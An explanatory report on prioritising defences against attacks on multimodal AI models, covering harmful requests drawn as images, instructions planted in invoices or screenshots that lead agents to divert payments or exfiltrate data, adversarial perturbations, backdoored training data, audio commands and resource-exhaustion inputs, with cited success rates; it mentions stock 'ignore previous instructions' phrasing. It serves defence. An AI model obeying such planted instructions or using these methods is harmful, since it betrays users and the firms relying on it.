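# Ranking attacks on multimodal AI models by frequency, effort and severity to decide which defences come first

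## What multimodal models are and why their defenders must set priorities

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as text together with images, audio or video. Most multimodal models in everyday use are language models with extra inputs, so a user can photograph a receipt and ask for the total, or let the model look at screenshots while it operates a computer. Each extra input also gives attackers another way in. The teams that run these systems cannot guard every input at once, so they rank kinds of attack by how often they occur, how far software can automate them, how much effort they take and how much harm they do, and build defences roughly in order of that ranking.

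### How a picture or a sound reaches the language model

A language model represents each token, a small piece of text, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A picture has to be converted into the same form. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and Ding, 2026) describes a design that it calls typical of current models. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, turns the picture into feature vectors. A projector then converts these into vectors of the length that the language model uses for text, called visual tokens. If a picture yields 500 visual tokens and the user's question 20 text tokens, the language model processes all 520 as one sequence through the same layers. *MS-Resampler* (2026) reports the same pipeline of encoder, projector and language model across systems that otherwise differ in architecture.

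Sound is processed in a similar way. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes an audio encoder that turns the waveform into vectors, which the model then combines with the vectors from other inputs. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) treats video as many images with a time dimension added. Some systems transcribe speech first, so the language model gets only the transcript, which defenders can inspect with a text filter.

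The visual tokens strongly affect the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with random noise in 13 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, every model's accuracy on a benchmark of questions about pictures fell by 38 to 50 percentage points. Whoever controls the picture therefore controls much of the information the model uses. Encoders also add weaknesses of their own. Jain and colleagues explain that tiny computed changes that fool an ordinary image classifier can also fool the encoder, which then passes the error to the language model. Combining inputs can also fail, even when each input looks harmless alone. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that a defence can no longer assume which type of input the attacker has tampered with.

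### Why a text filter misses words in an invoice

Suppose an employee in an accounts department uploads a scanned invoice to an AI assistant and types a request to record it and report the due date. Someone has added a printed line to the invoice that tells the assistant to change the supplier's bank details. A filter that inspects typed text lets the employee's harmless request through. The model can still read the added line, but the filter misses it because the line is converted from pixels to feature vectors and then to visual tokens without ever becoming text.

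Vendors know about this gap and have closed it only in part. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a filtering service called Bedrock Guardrails that developers place around a model. When AWS previewed image filtering for the service, it detected prompt attacks (AWS's name for jailbreaks and injected instructions) only in text. AWS later extended that detection to images (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters*, 2025). According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, the text filter is on by default, but developers must switch the image filter on. Prompt-attack detection in images works in four of the service's regions. If an image contains text, the filter evaluates only the first 100 words, and an invoice with two addresses, a list of items and payment terms can easily run longer. The sample code on the same page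 applies the prompt-attack category to text alone. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes its Prompt Shields tool as scanning text.

For the attack to work, the line must get past the filter and the model must then act on it. The evidence on this second step is more favourable to defenders than the invoice story suggests. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two incompatible instructions, one typed and one written in an image. The models followed either instruction almost perfectly when it was given alone. When given both, they followed the typed one between 2 times (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 300 times (Kimi-K2.6) as often as the one in the image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training, which teaches models to obey typed instructions and to describe pictures.

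Relying on that habit would be a mistake. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found that earlier methods of writing instructions into an image succeeded at most 18% of the time against commercial models when the user had set a real task. Their own method succeeded at least 47% of the time on commercial models, including GPT-5.5, and at least 82% of the time on open-weight models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) records a test similar to the invoice case. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to deal with the action items in a picture of a meeting plan. It mistook a planted line for one of them and ran a command that sent data out of the computer.

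A team could convert every uploaded picture to text so that its existing filter can inspect the words. But if it then gives the model that text instead of the picture, the attacker's instructions reach the model as text, the form in which models are most likely to follow them. The team can avoid this problem by converting a copy of the picture for the filter alone.

### Who attacks, and what the attacker can see

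In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who types a request or uploads a picture to get the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that a model will read while working for someone else. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with showing this attack against real applications. Microsoft's Prompt Shields documentation makes the same distinction between "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks", and identifies the attacker in the second as a third party.

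The vocabulary is not settled. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), Willison objected that NIST, the US standards institute, had wrongly filed jailbreaking under prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues call an injection "direct" if it arrives in a document the user uploaded, which would make the invoice attack direct. For ranking, though, the useful facts are who wrote the instruction and whose task the model was supposed to be doing. The employee uploaded the invoice but did not write the instruction in it, and the employee's firm bears the loss, so the attack belongs with indirect injection.

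The two attackers face different difficulties. Chen and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker's picture need not compete with anything, because the user already wants the forbidden result. A planted instruction has to override a legitimate task. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64% success against GPT-4-turbo, by now an old model, but according to Chen and colleagues the test included no competing user task, which is one reason to treat the figure with caution. The jailbreaker also sees the answer and can try again at once, while someone who sends a doctored invoice may never see what the victim's assistant did with it, although they can test the attack first on their own account with the same service.

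Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. Li and colleagues give the standard definitions. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, black-box access means only the ability to send inputs and see outputs, and grey-box access lies between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model and get close to white-box access, which is why Kapoor and colleagues call open-source models particularly susceptible. An outsider attacking a commercial service usually has black-box access. Of 65 studies Jain and colleagues tabulated, 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

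An attacker could compute a harmful image on an open model and send it to a closed one, hoping the attack transfers. Chen and colleagues tried two existing methods for doing this, and both had a 0% success rate on every model they tested. They suggest that forcing an unknown model to produce one exact string is far harder than flipping a classifier's label, because a classifier with ten labels has only ten possible outputs, while a language model can produce an astronomical number of strings. If they are right, defenders of closed models can give some attacks a much lower priority because attackers lack access to the model's internals.

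### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. It depends as much on the target as on the attack. Zhang and colleagues delivered the same seven fixed templates as text in uploaded documents and measured success rates of 0% on GPT-5.5, 17.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100% on Grok 4.3. Once attackers could adapt to the model's responses, the worst-case rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 17.9% to 98.2%. The rate also depends on how the goal is defined. The document test by Zhang and colleagues counts any call to the targeted function, whatever its details, whereas Chen and colleagues set out to elicit a call with the attacker's exact arguments.

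Frequency and success rate must also count attempts the same way, either as single queries or as whole campaigns. *SecPO* (2026), a proposal for training models against injection, reports the success of adaptive image attacks as ASR@1600, presumably success within 1,600 queries. The rates were 77 to 100% for the undefended model and for an earlier defence, and 0% for the new one. If a single query succeeds with a probability of 0.3% and queries are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,600 succeeds is 1 − 0.997^1600, or about 99%. A defender who multiplies that 99% by the number of single queries in the logs will overstate the losses by a factor of about 330.

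### The four quantities and the expected loss

Defenders need a ranking because they cannot install every defence, and each one has drawbacks and stops only some attacks. Zhang and colleagues propose turning all untrusted text into images before the model reads it, which exploits the habit described above. Their defence cut attack success sharply on most models, but it offers no protection against attacks that arrive as images. It also lowered the scores of two of three models by 9 to 10 percentage points on a benchmark of software repairs. SecPO is more promising because its training used only text injections yet also stopped the image attacks, while the model's score on ordinary document questions fell by only 0.8 points. That result comes from one open-weight model, and a firm that rents a closed model cannot retrain it in this way.

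A ranking needs four quantities for each class of attack.

- **Frequency** is the number of attempts per unit of exposure, for example per million images processed or per month of service. Fifty attempts among ten thousand images and fifty among ten million are very different frequencies.
- **Automation** is the share of the work of finding, building and repeating an attack that software does without a person. One of the attackers in Zhang and colleagues' tests was a language-model agent that proposed, tried and refined injections by itself.
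- **Attacker effort** is the skill, access, time, computing and money that an attacker spends per successful attack. The same tests also employed seven human experts for 144 hours in all, at a cost of about US$20,000. That is the price of a campaign, which one would still have to divide by its successes.
- **Severity** is the harm done if an attack succeeds, in a given deployment. The planted line on the invoice spoils a summary if the assistant can only summarise, and diverts money if it can edit payment records.

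Two of these go into the formula for expected loss over a stated period, together with the success rate:

Expected loss = frequency × attack success rate × severity

The expected loss calculation deliberately leaves out automation and effort. A diverted payment of $40,000 costs the firm $40,000 whether the attacker worked for a month or ran a script. Automation changes the number of attempts to expect next year, and perhaps the success rate, since software can keep trying. If automated tools raise the attempts from 2 a year to 20, the higher frequency alone raises the expected loss tenfold, and multiplying by a separate automation score would count the same change twice. Automation and effort are still useful as predictors, especially where there is little past data.

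### A daily nuisance against a once-a-decade disaster

Suppose the team behind the invoice assistant has two engineers free for one project. Employees jailbreak the assistant for fun, and somebody has to clean up about once a day. The team also fears that a planted instruction could divert a whole run of supplier payments, and it expects such an attack to succeed about once in ten years. All figures below are invented for illustration.

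| | Attempts per year | Success rate | Successes per year | Harm per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak for fun | 7,300 | 5% | 365 | $200 | $73,000 |
| Diverted payment run | 2 | 5% | 0.1 | $5,000,000 | $500,000 |

The payment run ranks first by expected loss, by a factor of nearly seven, but it would probably not appear in a ranking by number of incidents. If such disasters happen at random once a decade on average, a three-year log has about a 74% chance of containing none, while it will contain more than a thousand jailbreaks. Practitioners do not go by counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that they again put prompt injection at the top of the risk list of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, although few incidents have been recorded.

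The team still needs judgement to use the formula. The two expected losses are equal if the disaster happens about once every 68 years. If it is rarer than that, the engineers should work on the jailbreaks. But a three-year log would probably be empty whether the disaster happened once every ten years or once every hundred, so the team can't tell from an empty log whether the disaster is that rare.

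## Dividing attacks into classes that can be compared

The first step in ranking attacks is to choose the classes, because the order can depend on them. The invoice team's table had two rows, one for jailbreaks and one for diverted payment runs. The team could also have split the jailbreaks by language, or put everything that arrives in a picture into a single row, and either choice might have changed the order even though the attacks were the same.

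### How splitting and merging change the order

In an invented example, a service records 900 incidents in one year in which users sent harmful requests as pictures of text, 150 in each of six languages, and 200 incidents in which someone planted instructions in a picture. If pictures of text form one class, that class is the most frequent. If each language is a separate class, planted instructions come first and the six languages tie for second.

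Each row should hold the incidents that one defence can reach, so the choice between the split and merged tables depends on what the team can build. Suppose any defence prevents 60% of the incidents it covers. If one program can read the text in all six languages and pass it to a filter, building it prevents 540 incidents, while a defence against planted instructions prevents 120. A team using the split table would then start with the defence that prevents fewer incidents. If every language needs its own defence, the first one built against pictures of text prevents only 90 incidents, and the merged table would wrongly put pictures of text ahead of planted instructions.

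The same holds for expected losses, which are also easy to miscalculate. Suppose a row combines 900 attempts that succeed 40% of the time and cost $10 per success with 100 attempts that succeed 2% of the time and cost $100,000 per success. The two expected losses are $3,600 and $200,000, or $203,600 together. A team that averages over attempts gets a success rate of 36.2% and a severity of $10,009. Multiplying these by 1,000 attempts gives about $3.6 million, nearly 18 times the correct total. To get the right total, the team has to average severity over the 362 successes, which gives about $562. But no incident in the row costs close to $562, and a reader of the table couldn't tell that two of them cost $100,000 each.

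### Dividing by the attacker's goal

Jain and colleagues sort attacks into four families by their main goal. Integrity attacks make the model misinterpret visual or audio input. Safety attacks, which include jailbreaks, make it produce forbidden content. Control attacks make it follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's, and poisoning attacks corrupt it during training. Of the 65 studies in their table, 20 cover integrity attacks, 21 safety, 14 control and 11 poisoning. One study is counted under both safety and poisoning because it plants a backdoor to jailbreak the model.

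They divide attacks this way because one method can work through several kinds of input, so sorting by input would separate related attacks. An attack's goal also gives some indication of its severity, since a wrong caption and a hijacked agent do very different damage.

These families don't show a defender which route an attack takes. The safety family contains harmful requests spoken aloud, harmful requests drawn as text in a picture, and computed noise that weakens a model's refusals. Software that reads text out of pictures helps against the drawn requests but not against the noise. The four families also leave out attacks on availability, which slow a service down or run up its costs without needing a forbidden answer, so a team that copied the families into its table would never rank those attacks.

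### Dividing by input type

Engineers may find it natural to group attacks by input, with one row each for images, audio and video, because each input has its own encoder and often its own code. The rows are very uneven: of the 65 studies, 58 involve images or video, 9 involve audio, 4 are specifically about video and 7 use no visual input (a study can count more than once). Jain and colleagues interpret these counts as showing where researchers have looked, and caution against using them to compare risk.

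An "images" row would also group the jailbreaker's picture with the doctored invoice, although they involve different attackers and different defences. It would separate an instruction planted in a picture from the same instruction planted in the text of a web page, even though both are stopped by a rule that the assistant must ask a person before it changes bank details.

Li and colleagues also criticise earlier surveys for separating attacks on the vision side from attacks on the text side. Some attacks consist of signals that look harmless in isolation and cause harm only in combination, so they fit neither class. Li and colleagues instead classify attacks by whether the model fails when processing one input, matching different inputs to each other, or combining them. This is useful to people who design models, but a firm that rents a closed model sees only the input and the answer, and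 can't tell from its logs which internal step failed.

### Dividing by knowledge, intention and execution

Kapoor and colleagues, writing for practitioners, describe each attack along three dimensions. The attacker's knowledge is white-box or black-box. The intention is targeted, meaning the attacker wants a particular outcome, or untargeted, meaning any error will do. Execution has five options: computing a small change to the input, poisoning the training data, finding out whether a given item was in the training data (membership inference), reconstructing training data (model inversion), and manipulating one kind of input to change how the model handles another (cross-modal attacks). If every combination were possible, there would be 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 classes.

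This scheme includes the two privacy attacks, which a defender might otherwise forget. But it sorts attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge of the model, which can change during a single attack. Ni, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization*, built their inputs with full access to an open model and then submitted them to other models as an ordinary user would. The attack was white-box when they made the picture and black-box when they used it, but the defender's log contains only the picture. The label "targeted" is too broad to help much with severity, because it covers both a wrong caption chosen by the attacker and the theft of one person's data.

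Kapoor and colleagues also include a matrix that pairs the input an attacker manipulates with the input type affected, and they mark the combinations for which they found no research. A team in a hurry could easily mistake those combinations for safe ones.

### A test for a class, and eight classes

None of these divisions was designed to match attack classes to defences, so a defender has to combine parts of all three. A workable test for a class is whether one defence that the team could realistically install would cut the success rate of most attacks in it by at least a set amount, such as half. The table gives a working list of classes and the defence that defines each one. Listing a defence there does not mean that it is good enough.

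| Class | Usual attacker | Defence that should reach most members |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests shown as images of text | The user | Read the text out of the image and filter it |
| Instructions in images that an agent reads | A third party | Limit what the agent may do without approval |
| Adversarial perturbations | Either | Train the encoder to resist them |
| Audio attacks | Either | Transcribe the sound and filter the transcript |
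| Video attacks | The user | Check the frames together as one message |
| Altered objects or signs in the physical world | A third party | Check the model's answer against another sensor |
| Poisoned training or retrieval data with a visual trigger | A third party or a supplier | Control and record where data comes from |
| Inputs that exhaust computing resources | The user | Limit the cost of each request and each account |

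The list leaves out membership inference and model inversion. A hospital that trained a model on its patients' scans should add a row for them.

### Harmful requests shown as images of text

The user uploads a picture of the words of a request that the model would refuse if typed. The model can read the words, but according to Jain and colleagues, safety training is commonly strongest for text input, so the model is more likely to answer.

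Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, measured the effect in seven languages. They drew three samples of 140 harmful prompts from a public collection, machine-translated them from English into six other languages, and sent them to three models as typed text and as pictures, both with and without a standing instruction to ignore all safeguards. Each picture was just one line of black type on white. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the success rates without the instruction to ignore safeguards for three of the languages, and the unweighted average over all seven.

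| Success rate, typed → as a picture | English | Slovenian | Valencian | Average of seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1% → 5% | 2% → 21% | 1% → 32% | 1.3% → 16.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11% → 4% | 5% → 22% | 3% → 6% | 4.9% → 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 2% → 3% | 9% → 29% | 5% → 16% | 3.4% → 11.9% |

Drawing the request as a picture roughly doubled the average success rate on Llama 4 Scout and raised it about twelvefold on GPT-4.1 mini. In English the effect was small, and on Llama 4 Scout the picture lowered the rate. Combining the picture with the instruction to ignore safeguards often made the attack less successful. On GPT-4.1 mini in Valencian, adding the instruction lowered the rate from 32% to 21%.

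Derner and Batistič only spot-checked the translations, so clumsy wording may account for some of the differences between languages. They tested only languages that use the Latin alphabet, seven in all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. A team that wants a success rate for this class should repeat the test on its own model and weight the languages by its own traffic, since the rate for the same model could be anywhere from 5% to 32%.

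Whether the languages need separate rows depends on the defence. Derner and Batistič suggest extracting the text from the picture and passing it to an ordinary text filter. If both the extraction and the filter work for Slovenian, the class passes the test and stays as one row. If the filter works only for English, the Slovenian pictures need their own row until someone fixes the filter.

### Instructions in images that an agent reads

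This class also consists of typographic attacks, which put readable words into an image, but here the words come from a third party. The attack works when the model follows these words as instructions instead of only reading them. The words need not look harmful. "Forward this file to the address below" is a normal request to make of an assistant, so a filter that looks for forbidden subjects would not catch it.

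*VPI-Bench* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer or a browser on five platforms (Amazon, Booking, the BBC's site, a messenger and email). It reports separately how often an agent attempted a task planted by an attacker and how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three runs. On Amazon, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 attempted the task in 5.6% of cases and the attack succeeded in 4.4%. For its successor, Sonnet 3.7, the rates were 47.8% and 31.7%. On the messenger and in email, the rates for both models often exceeded 40%. The agents that could only use a browser typically attempted the task every time on Amazon, Booking and the BBC.

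These models are old, but the success rates of 47% and more that Chen and colleagues found on recent commercial models, described above, suggest that the weakness has lasted. A ranking can also become outdated when a model is upgraded. Moving from one Sonnet version to the next raised the success rate on Amazon pages about sevenfold.

An agent that starts on the attacker's task and gets stuck does less harm than one that finishes, but the defence has failed just as badly. Counting only completed attacks as successes keeps the estimate of expected loss accurate. Unfinished attempts are worth recording separately, because a more capable agent may complete the same task.

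Limiting what an agent may do without approval helps against nearly every attack in this class, whatever the image looks like. The class therefore includes a poster with an instruction for a camera-equipped robot to open a door, even though the poster is a physical object.

### Video attacks, and where a still picture ends

A video reaches the model as a series of frames, so an attacker can spread a harmful request over several of them. *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting* (Wang, He and colleagues, CVPR 2026) tested three open models (VideoLLaMA2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B) on 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 safety policies, and two closed models (GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on a subset of 160.

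The researchers compared three ways of showing a request. A single picture of the text succeeded 25.9% of the time on average. Repeating that picture four times in a four-second video raised the average to 28.6%. The average reached 36.4% when the video's four frames each worded the request differently and the researchers had selected them to resemble harmless frames. This third method succeeded 33.8% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and 30.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

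Wang and colleagues attribute this to how models represent videos internally. They compared the vectors that two Qwen models computed for harmful and harmless inputs, and found that harmful videos lay closer to harmless ones than harmful pictures did. The closer an input lay to the harmless ones, the less likely the model was to begin a refusal. This is only a correlation, but it is fairly strong (between 0.56 and 0.85 in absolute value) and fits their suggestion that models have had less safety training on video than on pictures.

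Their broader claim that video is the weaker channel needs some care. They also converted five other kinds of picture into repeated-frame videos, including ordinary pictures and pictures with computed noise. Across all six kinds, the average success rate rose for three and fell for three. Varying the frames seems to matter more than the video format alone.

Wang and colleagues' test of defences separates the two classes more precisely. They tried two system prompts, which are standing instructions a developer places before every conversation. Earlier researchers had written one to defend against text in pictures, and Wang and colleagues wrote the other to cover video as well.

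| Success rate | No defence | Prompt written for pictures | Prompt written for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a single picture | 24.3% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| The same picture repeated as a video | 25.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Video with varied frames | 38.8% | 35.6% | 26.3% |

The prompt written for pictures cut the attack's success rate by two thirds on single pictures and by more than three quarters on repeated ones, but by only 8% on varied frames. A video that repeats one picture therefore belongs in the same row as pictures, and a video with varied frames needs its own row. A team that sorted by file type would group both videos together and expect one defence to handle them. The newer prompt cuts success on varied frames by about a third, which is still less than half.

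### Audio attacks

Attackers can use sound in two ways. They can speak a harmful request, which the model may answer because its safety training covered typed words better than spoken ones. Or they can compute a change to a recording that people barely notice but the model processes as a command. Kapoor and colleagues trace the second method through speech recognition. Carlini and Wagner adjusted a recording step by step until a recogniser transcribed it as any phrase they chose. Qin and colleagues later hid the change beneath louder sounds that listeners notice instead.

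For spoken requests, Jain and colleagues cite tests by Yang and colleagues (2024) in which harmful spoken questions had high success rates against models that accept audio. They also cite Roh and colleagues (2025), who found that different languages and accents substantially increased the success of audio jailbreaks. Language has a similar effect with pictures of text, and the same precaution applies here, so the success rate in the table has to come from the accents that the service's users actually have.

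Audio attacks form one class or two, depending on how the product processes sound. If the language model receives only a transcript, a hidden command can reach it only as words. The same text filter can then inspect hidden commands and spoken requests, so the team can rank them as one class. If the model receives the sound directly, a separate transcriber may miss a command that an attacker computed for the model's own encoder. The team then needs separate rows for speech and computed sound.

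### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation changes many pixels by a small amount each, commonly by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale for each colour. The attacker looks for a change δ to the picture x such that no value in δ is larger than the limit ε, in either direction, and the model gives the answer the attacker wants when shown x + δ. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel's values, change them slightly, and repeat.

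NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates this on PaliGemma 2, an open model, using a photograph of a red traffic light and the fixed question of whether to stop or go. The model scores every possible next token and, in this setup, outputs the one with the highest score. Four steps into the calculation, "stop" led "go" by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty by 13.7 to 5.6. NVIDIA could also make the model answer "eject", which the designers of a stop-or-go system would probably not have planned for. A program that accepts only "stop" or "go" would reject "eject" but let the wrong "go" through.

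A single demonstration on one picture doesn't establish a success rate. In jailbreak experiments on five models, Wang and colleagues included a picture with noise that had worked on another open model. On four of the models, it succeeded 0.6% to 4.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% to 4.0% for an ordinary picture, so the noise added almost nothing. On the fifth, VideoLLaMA2-7B, it succeeded 25.4% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the ordinary picture. Perturbations can therefore be almost certain to work against a model the attacker has a copy of and nearly useless against others, and the success rate in the table should reflect which case applies.

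Jain and colleagues describe training the encoder on perturbed pictures as a more robust but more costly defence than blurring or compressing the input, which gives only partial protection against attackers who adapt. A firm that rents a closed model can't retrain the encoder, so it has to rely on its supplier to do it.

### Altered objects and signs in the physical world

In this class, the attacker changes something that a camera will later see, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic light. The calculation is similar to the one for perturbations, except that the attacker controls only a patch of the picture and can change it as visibly as they like.

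NVIDIA computed such a patch on a white square in the traffic-light photograph to imitate a sticker, but explained that it would probably fail on a street. The patch depends on exact placement, and on light, shadows and camera noise that no attacker can fix in advance. Attackers can make a patch more reliable by computing it over many shifted, rotated and relit versions of the scene. Jain and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2025) for triggers designed to keep working under such physical conditions, so a low success rate for simple stickers shouldn't be assumed for the whole class.

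Physical attacks get their own row because upload filters are of little use when nobody uploads anything. A vehicle or robot can instead compare the model's answer with a second source, such as a conventional traffic-light detector or a map, and that check works whether the sign has a computed patch or a coat of paint on it. The same patch in a banner advertisement on a screenshot should count as a perturbation, because a screenshot has no shadows and the pixels arrive exactly as the attacker made them.

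### Poisoned training or retrieval data

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its total error over all the examples. If J(f(x), y) is the error of model f on a picture x whose correct answer is y, an attacker who adds pairs (x′, y′) to the data also adds the terms J(f(x′), y′) to the total. Ordinary training then teaches the model to answer y′ whenever it sees x′, with no further effort from the attacker. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its invoice assistant on old scans, and an attacker adds a few scans that have a small blue stamp and are labelled as approved. The finished assistant handles normal invoices well but approves any invoice with the stamp.

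Jain and colleagues describe several experiments of this kind. Shadowcast (Xu and colleagues, 2024) paired normal-looking pictures with misleading text. A few such pairs were enough to change a model's behaviour, and the effect carried over to models of other designs and survived image compression. Liu and Zhang (2025) put a backdoor into a vision encoder, so every model later built on that encoder inherited it. Yin and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that became active when the conversation turned to a particular object, without needing a stamp or other mark.

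For backdoor attacks, "success rate" means the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's answer. This rate can be very high once the backdoor is in place, but the attacker may fail to get the planted data into the training set. A team that multiplies the success rate by the number of attempts to plant data will overstate the loss unless it also accounts for the chance that the data gets into the training set.

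Poisoned retrieval data works even if the model is never trained on it. The attacker adds a picture to a collection that the system searches when it answers, such as a product catalogue, and waits for a question that retrieves it. Methods that clean a backdoored model, for example by removing the parts that stay inactive on normal inputs, don't fix a poisoned catalogue. Poisoning training data and poisoning retrieval data both depend on somebody accepting data from a source they should not have trusted. If the same people in a firm choose the training data and the retrieval data, one set of rules can cover both. A firm that buys its model ready-made controls only the catalogue, so it should put the two attacks in separate classes.

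### Inputs that exhaust computing resources

A language model writes its answer one token at a time until it produces a token that marks the end. Each token takes time and electricity. An input that makes the end token less likely can turn a one-line caption into a page of text, and other users have to wait.

Ni and colleagues combined a slightly altered picture with a specially built question. They tested five open models on 1,000 photographs from each of two standard collections, repeated the tests with three random samples, and capped every answer at 512 tokens. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average answer to photographs from the first collection grew from 80 to 441 words, and the time per request grew from 4.6 to 24.0 seconds. On BLIP-2, an older model, the time grew from 0.4 to 19.6 seconds. The proportional increase is far larger on BLIP-2 mainly because it normally answers in about eight words.

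They then simulated four copies of a model that ordinary users kept 80% busy. For Qwen2.5-VL, the queue overflowed when attack requests made up about 4 to 6% of the traffic. For BLIP-2, less than 1% was enough.

These results are multiples, but the expected-loss formula needs a success rate, so the team has to decide how much longer an answer must get to count as a success. Ni and colleagues also sent 500 of their inputs to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a closed model. If success means making the answer more than 20% longer, the attack succeeded 18.8% of the time. But the median answer grew by only 7%, which few people would notice on a bill. The team could instead leave out the success rate and multiply the number of requests by the average extra cost per request.

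Under the defence test, this attack does not belong with perturbations, although the altered picture contains one. Heavily compressing the picture reduced the extra cost by only 8.6%, blurring it reduced the extra cost by 1.5%, and storing it with fewer brightness levels increased the cost in one setting. A content filter on the typed text rejected at most 1.2% of the requests, since they contain nothing forbidden. Even a program designed to stop repetitive answers achieved only 3.7%, because these answers are long without repeating themselves.

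The defences did little better against three older attacks of the same kind. Averaged over the nine defences other than the repetition stopper, the reductions ranged from 5.7 to 17.5%. Limiting each account to five requests a minute helped more on Qwen2.5-VL, where the delay for the slowest 5% of ordinary requests fell from more than 40 times its normal level to between 13 and 16 times. On BLIP-2, the delay stayed above 75 times its normal level. A lower cap on answer length would limit every attack in the class, since none can use more computing than the longest permitted answer, but it would also cut short the answers of users who need long ones.

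### Attacks that fit two classes

Some incidents will fit two rows, however carefully the team defines the rows. Jain and colleagues found that many effective attacks serve several goals at once, and their four families total 66 entries for 65 studies because one backdoor that produces a jailbreak is counted twice. One double entry does no harm in a survey, but in a defender's table it would count the same loss twice and could rank both rows above a third that should come first.

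The simplest rule is to enter each incident once, under the class whose defence would have stopped it. If two defences would have stopped it, the team enters it under the one it could install sooner and notes the other. The classes will change as defences improve. For example, if a new system prompt works equally well on single pictures and varied frames, those two classes can merge. The team should then recount its old incidents under the new classes, or the merged class will seem to have suddenly become more frequent.

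## Estimating how often each class of attack occurs

Many published counts of attacks leave out how many images, pages or recordings were checked, and some count successes or research papers instead of attempts. Detectors also catch some classes of attack far more easily than others, so a class can look rare only because it is hard to detect.

The basic calculation corrects for the last problem:

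Frequency = confirmed attempts ÷ (items checked × share of attempts the detector catches)

In an invented example, a filter flags 900 of 2 million uploaded images, and reviewers confirm that 720 of the flagged images contain harmful requests. If the filter catches 60% of the images with harmful requests, their frequency is 720 ÷ (2,000,000 × 0.6), or 600 per million images. Without correcting for the images the filter misses, the estimate would be 360 per million.

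Correcting logged counts for detection rates can change how the classes rank. Suppose planted instructions arrive equally often as ordinary text and as words in pictures, 100 times each per million items. A detector that catches 90% of the text attacks and 5% of the picture attacks will log 90 of the first and 5 of the second. A team that ranks attacks by these uncorrected counts will treat the text attack as 18 times as frequent.

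### What each source of counts gets wrong

A team's own logs are the best source, because the team knows how many items it checked. But a new service has no logs, and the team running an old one may never have looked for attacks in pictures or sound. These teams have to use counts made elsewhere, all of which have some bias.

| Source | What it counts | What inflates the count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
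| Web scans | Pages with planted instructions | Copies of one text, pranks | Unfamiliar wording, private pages, words in pictures |
| Incident databases | Publicly reported events | Press interest | Failed attempts, successes nobody noticed or disclosed |
| Providers' misuse reports | Cases a provider investigated and published | Stricter enforcement | Whatever the provider's detectors miss |
| Bug bounties | Flaws a company agreed to pay for | High rewards for some kinds of flaw | Repeated use of a known flaw |
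| Public attack contests | Attempts by invited attackers | Prizes, free retries | Targets and goals outside the rules |
| Research papers | Attacks new enough to publish | Fashion, models that are easy to test | Crude attacks that work |

Several of these sources are more useful for estimating quantities other than frequency. Contest organisers prompt the attempts by offering a prize, so 50,000 attempts in a week don't show how often anyone will attack an invoice assistant. The share of attempts that succeed is more informative. A bug bounty can prove that a flaw exists, but the company pays for it once, however often criminals have used it, if at all. A provider that doubles its team of investigators may publish twice as many cases even if attacks are no more frequent.

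Attackers also copy each other. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that the targets of prompt injection who reused an attack were already attackers, and that they mainly reused attacks that had succeeded against them. A few effective texts can therefore account for much of the total number of attacks in a contest.

Counts of papers are the least suitable basis for estimating how often attacks occur. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, cautions that its frequencies reflect the literature, not how common or risky an attack is in the real world, and that several attacks may come from one source, so they are not independent observations. As noted above, Jain and colleagues give a similar warning about their table of studies.

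### A count from 1.2 billion web addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) counts prompt injections in a web sample of known size. The sample was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, many of them variations on telling a model to ignore its previous instructions.

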